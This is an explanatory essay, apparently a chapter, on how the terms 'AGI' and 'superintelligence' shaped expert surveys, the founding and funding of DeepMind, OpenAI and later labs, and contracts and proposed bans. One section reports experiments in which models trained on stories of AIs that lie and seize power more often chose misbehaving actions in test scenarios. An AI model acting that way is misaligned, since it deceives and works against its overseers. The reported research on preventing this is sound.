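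The survey also comes close to testing an argument without its usual label. Respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is a plain-language version of the value specification problem. In 2023, 54 per cent called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

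There are reasons to trust these answers more than those of a typical online poll. *Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (Grace, 2025) explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and not risk, and that test respondents said aloud what they thought the questions meant. People who had thought little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. But the think-aloud tests evidently didn't remove the difference between answers about HLMI and FAOL.

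### Keeping "AGI" out of the question

Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They thought existing terms, such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", would associate the questionnaire with "certain groups or opinions". This is good evidence that specialists thought the labels had connotations strong enough to distort a survey. But they didn't give some respondents the old labels for comparison, so the survey can't show whether they were right.

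Müller and Bostrom's survey avoided the term "AGI" in its question, but 72 of its 170 replies came from people who had attended AGI conferences in Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute, where both men worked, had hosted those conferences. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that this group was the largest and the keenest to reply. Its answers differed a good deal from those of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

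| | AGI conference attendees | Most-cited AI authors |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 72 of 111 | 29 of 100 |
| Median date for a 50% chance of HLMI | 2040 | 2050 |
| Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | 90% | 50% |
| Mean chance that the outcome is an existential catastrophe | 24% | 8% |

People who attended AGI conferences expected AI to achieve more, sooner, and feared it more. They presumably attended because they already held such views, so the comparison is little evidence of how the term "AGI" affected them.

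The meaning of Müller and Bostrom's term, HLMI, later changed. They defined it as machine intelligence that could do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. By 2016 it had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives a third definition, used in a 2019 survey, in which the H stood for "human-level" and machines had to collectively do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts notes in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that the 2019 researchers also reworded or altered many of the questions. Differences between the HLMI dates in these surveys therefore partly reflect changes in the definition.

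### Newer forecasts of AGI

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had done worse. AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024, and Grace wrote a year later that the results were coming soon.

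More recently, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts and superforecasters on its LEAP panel about AGI by name. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026), a Korean article on how to score AI forecasts, LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms experts in the top tenth of their field at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. The median forecast for its arrival was 2050.

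In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists forecast whether more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so when. They therefore had to predict how other experts would apply the word as well as what machines would do. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters instead estimated when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave about a 20 per cent chance that he would do so by 2050, and experts about 45 per cent.

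Such questions are easy to misreport. The institute once presented LEAP's forecast of rapid AI progress by 2030 as the probability that it would happen. In fact, the average expert expected 23 per cent of panelists to say that the state of AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario. Readers objected, and a comment under *Introducing LEAP* records the correction.

Organisers of forecasting platforms write detailed tests so that users know in advance what will settle a question. Metaculus, one of the best-known platforms, has separate questions for "weak" and "strong" AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts tied to such tests fell from about 50 years to about five by 2025, even where the tests include robotics, so one easy definition alone doesn't explain the drop. They also estimate that changing how a question is asked, without changing the definition, can move the date by 10 to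 15 years. But definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

Some forecasters have responded by avoiding the term AGI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI systems that do research than only the best human researchers. Others still use the term without defining it. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027", and Lee asks how anyone will be able to score the prediction a year later.

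Differences in wording also make it hard to measure how AI researchers' views on slowing development have changed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35 per cent preferred slower progress. The two percentages don't measure the size of any shift, because the 2023 question was about which rate of global progress would make respondents most optimistic, and it offered no option to stop. Opinion may well have shifted, since AI advanced a great deal in those three years.

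### Experiments that change only the name

The clearest evidence that a name can matter comes from research on ordinary software that makes or supports decisions. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) varied the term for such a system in two studies of laypeople, with 397 and 622 participants. The choice of term changed how complex participants thought the system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

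This shows that words such as "algorithm" and "AI" carry connotations, because people took something from the name that wasn't in the description. "AGI" or "superintelligence" may not affect AI researchers in the same way, because specialists know more about the systems and have firmer opinions. But the HLMI results suggest that expertise does little to reduce the effect of wording when the subject is decades away.

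Ordinary polls may have a related problem even when the wording stays the same. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, pollsters report that net opinion reverses sharply depending on what people take "AI" to mean. They suggest that experts and the public may have been thinking about different things in the 2026 Stanford AI Index, where 73 per cent of experts but only 23 per cent of the public expected AI to be good for jobs. That could explain part of the gap, but experts also tend to have safer jobs and more to gain from the technology.

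The format of a question can affect answers even more than the name of its subject. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in different formats. When people saw example odds of other unlikely events, their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. A study of how the word "superintelligence" affects fear of extinction would need to keep the rest of the question identical, because a change in format could easily have a larger effect than the word.

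### How a community passes on its concepts

Surveys question people at one point in time, and usually alone. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University instead studied how people come to share the concepts. They describe AI safety as an *epistemic community*, a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge. It formed from the early 2000s around existential risk, AGI, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

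They examined four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their 2024 paper shows how these fit together by following an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers from the same forums. Nobody has to order the student to study a particular problem.

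Concepts could become fixed along this route because a forecasting question has to name an event and a prize has to state a problem. A newcomer therefore meets "AGI" as something with a probability and a date before meeting the argument about whether it is a useful idea. This is an inference from the kinds of activity described, but it fits the LEAP question and the tournament about Bostrom's opinion.

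The effect of wording is hard to isolate because the book gives students arguments as well as a title, and the forums provide friends, advice and job openings. In 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also paid for many of the community's organisations and projects, until the exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the parallel "AI ethics" community in depth. A comparison might have shown whether people with different vocabulary but similar forums and prizes settled on different problems.

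*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) is more closely related to the labels. It contrasts a broad and a narrow idea of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad idea, which counts a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and so includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The narrow idea is that AI safety is mainly or only about catastrophes that future systems might cause. They argue that many researchers would agree with the broad idea if asked but use the narrow one in practice.

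Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a series of quotations as evidence. For example, Wikipedia's article first mentions accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes the field as "particularly concerned with existential risks". Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, introduces "AGI safety" as a response to the danger that machines much more intelligent than people will pursue conflicting goals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini read his choice of "AGI safety" as a signal that he has the narrow idea in mind. They add that another researcher, Samuel Bowman, uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably.

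They think this matters because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult. This is plausible, and sociologists have found the same in other disciplines. But the word "AGI" probably didn't cause the narrowing, since by their own account the catastrophic idea of the field is as old as the phrase "AI safety", which suggests no such limit. The examples also show that the narrow usage exists but don't establish how common it is. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 per cent of researchers thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven scenarios listed. Many of them would not call themselves safety researchers, so this result doesn't refute the claim, but it does limit the claim to a particular community.

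Nerlich's history of the word "superintelligence" helps date the term's use, but it covers books of every kind. A count of safety papers, sorted by the label they use and the problem they study, would be more informative, though it wouldn't show whether the label or the problem came first.

### The missing experiment

Researchers have tested whether the wording of a question affects the dates people predict, and whether the name of a system affects how much people trust it. Almost none have tested whether the choice between "AGI", "superintelligence" and "transformative AI" affects which problems scientists work on or which proposals funders support.

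A foundation could test the label's effect with its own applications. It could send all its reviewers the same proposals, covering, say, one agent's goals, networks of agents, misuse and job losses. Half the reviewers would see them under a call for research on "AGI safety" and the other half under a call for research on "the safety of advanced AI". Each group would then divide a real budget. If the first group gave more to work on a single agent's goals, the difference would be due to the label, not to better machines or a new donor. Cost should be little obstacle, since AI Impacts paid about 2,000 of its respondents $50 each for 15 minutes.

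## How the talk helped bring about what it described

The first companies to aim at AGI left a fairly full record of how they found money and staff. Journalists interviewed the people involved, and a lawsuit between two of OpenAI's founders made many of their emails public. Nobody has run a controlled test of how a label affects grants, but these sources help show whether talk about AGI and superintelligence brought those technologies nearer, the kind of effect MacKenzie calls Barnesian.

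### From a conference to DeepMind

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist from London, spoke at the Singularity Summit about how to build AGI. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson calls the lecture an alibi. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the conference and might invest in DeepMind, Hassabis's new company.

A *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, reports that Shane Legg, who co-founded the company with Hassabis and had suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel, took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) also reports that Yudkowsky made the introduction to Thiel. Hassabis, once the world's second-best chess player under 14, knew that Thiel loved chess and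 used it to start a conversation at a party in Thiel's house. Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. The Breakdown, a financial newsletter, reports that his fund got nearly half the company in return.

This chain of events is therefore well supported. The Summit mattered because it gathered people who already took Hassabis's goal seriously. A prominent AI researcher had told Hassabis that his idea was "just nonsense", whereas Thiel had said at the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive.

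The vocabulary had less influence on Hassabis's own ambitions. Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted in another *Book review*, on LessWrong, that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd". In 1997, years before Legg suggested the term "AGI", Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day write a program to beat the best human Go player. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

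On MacKenzie's scale this is effective performativity, because people's use of an idea affected what happened. The effect may have been a matter of timing. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind, partly because he thought it had become too mainstream. If AI was mainstream by then, Hassabis could probably have found money elsewhere, perhaps two years later and on different terms.

### OpenAI and the fear of DeepMind

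Hassabis then helped to alarm Elon Musk, who would later finance Hassabis's main rival. Over lunch around 2012, Musk told him that he planned to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Metz and colleagues write that Musk had not thought of that danger and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. In early 2014 Musk tried to buy the company, but Hassabis sold it to Google.

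Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer, and Musk recommended it in August. The following February Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject.

Three months later, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he said, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in the same message, which the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduce. That December, the two men launched OpenAI with several researchers.

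The book probably encouraged both founders, but it was not the only cause and may not have been the main one. Musk's worry went back at least to the lunch with Hassabis. He had also quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page at a party in July 2015, when Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. In their 2015 emails, Musk and Altman repeatedly mention Google and DeepMind but never Bostrom.

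Ideas from the singularity debate affected at least one of OpenAI's policies. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk an essay arguing that it was dangerous to publish AI research openly. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the essay was about a hard takeoff, in which publishing everything would help somebody unscrupulous build an unsafe AI first. Musk agreed with his conclusion that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing its science was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

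In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AI, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the same message, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), he said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic, and "than anyone else" is hard to believe because other people invented the methods that worked. But the claim about DeepMind is correct, and Altman was in a position to know why he started OpenAI.

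### Did the warnings speed things up?

DeepMind's founders in 2010 and OpenAI's in 2015 both thought that somebody would build AGI, and that it would be safer if people like themselves, who understood the danger, did it first. OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind as the danger. In 2021 about 15 people who thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial left to found Anthropic, which they meant to run with tighter controls. Anyone who expects somebody to build AGI, and who trusts themselves more than their rivals, will reach the same conclusion. Each new laboratory then makes it more likely that somebody will build AGI, which is the Barnesian pattern.

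The talk also made one predicted outcome, a single dominant project, less likely. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into one careful project, close to what Bostrom calls a singleton. Musk dreaded this, and complained in 2016 of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His fear led him to finance a second project. MacKenzie would call this counterperformative, because acting on the prediction helped to make it false.

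Competition then affected how fast the companies released their work. According to the LessWrong reviewer's summary of Mallaby, OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

The case that advanced AI laboratories would have arisen anyway rests mainly on events of 2012. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students, one of them Sutskever, published a neural network that recognised common objects with surprising accuracy. After the Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million, they held an auction, and Google outbid Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind at $44 million. The bidders were responding to a result they could check, and three of the four were large companies that did not need a Singularity Summit. Hodson also reports Page saying, early in his career,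 that he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

An extra laboratory matters more when there are few others. Suppose each group trying to build AGI has an independent 20 per cent chance of succeeding within some period. Adding a second group raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 20 to 36 per cent, while adding a tenth raises it only from 87 to 89 per cent. Real laboratories copy each other and compete for the same staff, so their chances are not independent, but the general point holds. DeepMind started when very few people were trying to build AGI, so its founding probably mattered more than you would guess from the number of later companies.

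OpenAI started in a more crowded field but made a different technical bet. The same reviewer writes that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated the value of simply making models larger, and fell behind for a while as a result. Without OpenAI, large language models would probably have reached the public later. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, but the reviewer is not convinced and points out that hostile countries have cooperated over nuclear weapons.

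The warnings probably brought AGI research forward, though more likely by a few years than by decades. The terms themselves are harder to blame, because a founder who feared Google and had read Good's 1965 argument in plain language could have reasoned the same way. The label "singularity" contributed a meeting place and a donor who was already interested.

### Companies named for superintelligence

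By 2024 founders no longer had to disguise such an ambition as a talk on neuroscience, and they began putting it in the name.

| Organisation | Announced | Stated aim | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | To build a safe superintelligence as its only product | $1 billion in September 2024 and a reported $2 billion more by April 2025 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, whose chief executive came to lead the labs |
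| Microsoft's MAI Superintelligence Team | November 2025 | "Humanist superintelligence" that serves people and stays within limits | No total announced |

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners after leaving OpenAI. Investors valued it at a reported $32 billion in 2025, although it had nothing to sell and did not plan to sell anything before it reached its goal. In July 2025 Mira Murati, another former OpenAI executive, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, which had not released a product either and does not mention superintelligence in its name. Investors therefore seem to have been paying mainly for well-known people from OpenAI. The word "superintelligence" may still have helped, since they valued Sutskever's company at more than twice as much as Murati's.

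Meta changed labels under the same owner, Mark Zuckerberg. He said in January 2024 that the company's goal was general intelligence, and switched to "superintelligence" in mid-2025. In between, Meta's Llama 4 models had a disappointing reception, which gave him a good reason to hire new people and reorganise. Meta had also told investors in January 2025 that it would spend $60–65 billion on capital investments that year, so the new name cannot explain most of the planned spending.

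Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third co-founder, leads the Microsoft team. He wrote that he did not want an unbounded, highly autonomous system, and gave medical diagnosis as an early application. A system that surpasses every doctor at diagnosis would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in practically every field. Microsoft kept the impressive word "superintelligence" but added "humanist" to remove much of what had made it alarming. The team also appeared days after a new agreement with OpenAI left Microsoft free to pursue AGI by itself, which explains the timing more simply than a change in fashion would.

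Recruitment is better evidence of the influence of words, since some researchers accepted less money for the sake of a stated aim. OpenAI first offered its staff $175,000 a year. According to an email of February 2016, Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. Musk wrote before the launch that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. In their drafts, he and Altman both admitted that the pay was low and hoped that the goal would matter more.

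In the opening paragraphs they drafted, the founders promised to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make a profit. They did not use "AGI" or "superintelligence" there. They evidently thought a benevolent aim was the attraction, and they did not need the famous labels to express it.

Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding for OpenAI because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He offered to cover whatever others did not provide, but donors eventually gave the non-profit only about $135 million. The promise still helped make OpenAI look like a serious competitor while it was hiring. But the day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000 to help them resist counteroffers from DeepMind. Recruitment remained expensive even for labs with grand names, and by 2025 Meta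 was reportedly offering a few researchers more than $100 million each.

### What essays can show about spending

Company leaders also write about the future at length. Barkett compared Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words long, with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times longer. Both appeared in the autumn of 2024, and Barkett finds the same four moves in each:

- The writer distances himself from prophets and then prophesies. Amodei says he dislikes grandiosity, and goes on to predict a doubled human lifespan.
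- He presents the technology as the next step in history, not as something that companies chose to build. Altman sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked".
- He admits a risk and quickly returns to the benefits.
- He leaves out competitors and revenue, so that companies like his own seem necessary to the future he describes.

Barkett argues that two rivals with such different styles would not have converged on this pattern unless their position in the industry encouraged it. That is possible, but the argument rests on only two essays, with no comparison group. Testing it would require looking for the same pattern in essays by, say, the heads of drug companies or fusion start-ups. If it turned up there too, it would be an ordinary feature of optimistic business writing and would reveal little about AGI.

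Altman published his essay on 23 September 2024, nine days before OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round. Newspapers had reported the negotiations in August, so the essay could at most have helped to close a deal that was already well advanced.

Belsunces Gonçalves defines *deep hype* as overpromising about a transformation of civilisation so distant and uncertain that nobody can check the promise in the present. He argues that deep hype can go on attracting investment, whereas ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype about AGI. Four concern what the technology is, what it is for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for regulation, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

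His main evidence about spending is the size of the investments in OpenAI, including $10 billion from Microsoft in January 2023 and up to $40 billion from a group led by SoftBank in April 2025. These sums fit his theory, but by the second investment hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week, so investors were also buying a share of a popular product. He calls the paper theoretical, and it contains no test that could separate the two motives.

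One of his own examples also counts somewhat against the idea that nobody can check these promises. In 2011 Legg gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, and in November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 per cent. Legg's forecast has barely moved in fifteen years, and people will soon be able to judge it.

Researchers can measure the effect of a name on investors when a company changes its name and little else. In 2001 the economists Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that had adopted internet-related names during the dot-com boom. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares gained roughly 74 per cent more than market movements would have predicted, and the gains were similar whether or not a company did much business online. This is a measured example of effective performativity. Nobody seems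 to have done a comparable study of "AGI" or "superintelligence", and it would be difficult because most of the companies concerned are private or too large for one division's name to move the share price. For now the evidence about investment supports only MacKenzie's generic performativity, in which people in the market use the idea.

### Forecasts as timetables

A forecast can change behaviour without misleading anyone. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts of AGI can attract funding and talent, while pessimistic ones can reduce investment or make people complacent. They also argue that a shared forecast can help people coordinate, as Moore's law did once chip makers built their roadmaps on it. Moore said that such a trend, once established, becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

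Coordination was valuable because no company makes a chip alone. A firm that builds the machines for printing circuits has to start work years before a chip maker needs them, and its investment is wasted if the suppliers of materials are not ready at the same time. The roadmaps gave all of them a date and a specification.

A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 gives a date but no specification, so a chip factory, a power company or a safety researcher cannot use it to work out what to deliver by 2028. The closest equivalent to Moore's law in AI is the work on *scaling laws* that OpenAI published in 2020, which described how a language model's errors fall as developers increase its size, data and computing power. A company could use those curves, which do not involve AGI, to decide how large a model to build next.

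Forecasts of AGI might help governments and researchers coordinate their preparations. But Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Chip makers found out every couple of years whether they were keeping up with Moore's law, but people who coordinate around a date for AGI may get much less warning that they have all made the same mistake.

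### Stories that models learn from

Talk about AI can come true most literally through the text that developers use to train AI models. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents, including novels about rebellious machines, news stories and papers on AI risk. Its developer then trains it to play the part of a helpful AI assistant. If the model bases that part on how its training documents describe AIs, and many of those descriptions are of AIs that lie and seize power, it may become more likely to do the same. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew attention to this possibility in 2025, calling it *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

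An earlier experiment had shown that a model can act on a description without seeing an example. In *Taken out of Context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always answered in German. When asked to respond as Pangolin, a model could answer in German, although its training had included no German answers from Pangolin. This worked only if the training data described each chatbot in many different wordings. Internet writing about dangerous AI also describes it in many different ways.

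Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and varied only what the training data said about AI. They trained one model on ordinary data, another on data with discussion of AI removed, and two more on ordinary data plus many artificial documents. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other. The researchers then described situations in which an AI could gain something by misbehaving, and asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action.

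| Training data | Bad action chosen |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% |

Existing writing about AI seems to have made the model worse, since removing it lowered the share of bad choices by 14 percentage points. Adding more bad examples raised the share by only six points. Each question had two options, so a model choosing at random would make the bad choice 50 per cent of the time. The first and third models were close to that rate, and calling them malicious would be an overstatement. The most impressive result came from the model that had read about well-behaved AIs, which made the bad choice only 9 per cent of the time, far below chance. It also did well on questions for which the researchers had not written matching documents.

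These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a good answer on a test does not guarantee good behaviour in a long task with real tools. The differences shrank but did not disappear when the researchers gave the models the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Within the experiment, this is a very clear case of Barnesian performativity, because the researchers controlled the descriptions and the models came to resemble them. It is much less certain how far the same thing has happened in commercial models, whose developers do far more of this later training.

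Anthropic has used this effect deliberately. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Claude on stories in which AIs behave well, and on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Both improved the models' behaviour. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misconduct on a test made of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite a different task. A model trained on cases that closely resembled the test did better on the test but no better in separate audits, so some examples of good conduct evidently generalise better than others.

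The experiments suggest that developers can address the problem through their choice of training data, by removing frightening scenarios or adding better documents. Researchers could then go on discussing the dangers with one another, which would restrict them less than being careful about publishing such scenarios, as some people think they should be. However, a model that has never read about deceptive AI may be less useful to people who are trying to detect it.

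None of these experiments varied the label. Tice, Radmard and colleagues changed what AIs did in the documents, but not whether the documents called them "AI", "AGI" or "superintelligence". A model that its developer describes as an AI assistant might be influenced more by a story about an AI assistant than by one about a superintelligence. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models on the same stories with only the noun changed, which would be far easier than running the equivalent experiment on people.

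## The labels in contracts, bans and government orders

Researchers can change their definition of "AGI" from one paper to the next with little harm, but when a contract or criminal law uses the word, somebody has to decide whether a particular system fits it. A company's income or a person's liberty may depend on the answer. OpenAI and Microsoft struggled with this problem for seven years before removing the word from their most important contract terms.

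### The AGI clause

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed far more computing power than donors would pay for. In return, OpenAI promised to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. OpenAI's 2018 charter had defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The licence would not cover any system that met this definition, and the board of the OpenAI non-profit would decide when the company had built one.

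OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep Google from owning AGI, and the clause kept Microsoft from owning it. But the clause let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had been reached, and OpenAI stood to gain from declaring it, because it could then withhold its best technology from Microsoft, its largest investor. The charter's definition would have done little to stop a premature declaration, because it doesn't specify whether "most" work means most jobs or most wages, or whether physical work counts.

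In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum total profit its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. According to Wired, the contract called this "sufficient AGI", and Microsoft had to approve any claim that OpenAI had reached it.

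Profit is easier to check than generality, but it depends as much on the market as on the AI's capabilities. Apple made a profit of about $94 billion in its 2024 financial year by selling phones and services. If five companies had equally capable AI, they might compete the profits away.

Wired also reported in June 2025 that the clause had affected research. OpenAI staff had drafted a paper that sorted AI into five levels of general ability, and some people at the company worried that publishing it would make it harder to declare AGI later. OpenAI denied holding the paper back because of Microsoft. If Wired's sources were right, the term "AGI" influenced what researchers published through its legal consequences rather than what it suggests to readers.

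In a podcast that February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to announce its own AGI milestone, and said he would rather see the world economy grow by 10 per cent.

OpenAI and Microsoft had to renegotiate their contract when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The new terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI, but it would lose access to confidential research methods upon that confirmation or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. The companies did not publish the panel's membership or the definition of AGI it would use.

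The panel soon lost its importance, when the companies amended the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments would now run until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence until 2032 but lost its exclusivity.

| Agreement | What would change the terms | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that meets the charter's definition of AGI | OpenAI's board |
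| 2023, as reported | Systems capable of about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI, with Microsoft's approval |
| October 2025 | AGI, with no published test | A panel of experts |
| April 2026 | For payments and the product licence, the dates 2030 and 2032 | Nobody needs to |

Few organisations have had more reason to agree on a definition of AGI, or better lawyers to help them. They settled on a calendar.

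### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, that calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The institute's 2015 open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI had left out the word "superintelligence". The prohibition would stay until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports lifting the ban. The 2025 letter's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

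More than 100,000 people eventually signed the statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The statement was short, partly because it left the details to others, and this made it easier for people who disagree about most other things to support it.

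The usual objection is that nobody can say which system the ban covers. A ban on development has to apply before the system exists. Developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so they might break the law without knowing it until afterward.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered this objection in a debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball. According to *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, an anonymous summary of the debate, Tegmark's proposal needs no definition of superintelligence because developers would have to show that their systems will not cause particular harms. Governments treat new drugs this way, and it is a good answer to the objection. But the same standard would apply to a narrow system for designing viruses, so it makes the word "superintelligence" unnecessary and is a different policy from the one that 100,000 people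 signed.

The two conditions for lifting the ban are just as loose, because the statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether they have been met. This hardly matters for now, since the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were far from a consensus on safety by any ordinary definition. It would become a problem if opinion shifted and, say, 80 per cent of researchers thought it safe to proceed.

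The statement soon appeared in legislative documents. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a March 2026 bill, quotes it in support of a ban on new AI data centres. The bill does not need to define superintelligence. Its definition of an AI data centre includes any facility with a peak load above 20 megawatts that uses high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, and an inspector can check the load and the equipment.

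### Drafting a ban

American legislators had begun to define superintelligence a month before the statement came out. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI, report on whether it was approaching superintelligence, and present options that include nationalisation. Developers who stayed out of the programme would pay at least $1 million a day. According to Legisletter, a site that summarises bills, the act defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work by itself for long periods, match or exceed human performance in most domains, and potentially modify itself to escape human control. A rough definition does little harm in this bill, because the testers would only be studying how close a system was to superintelligence.

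Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison, has support from several employees of AI companies, and is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

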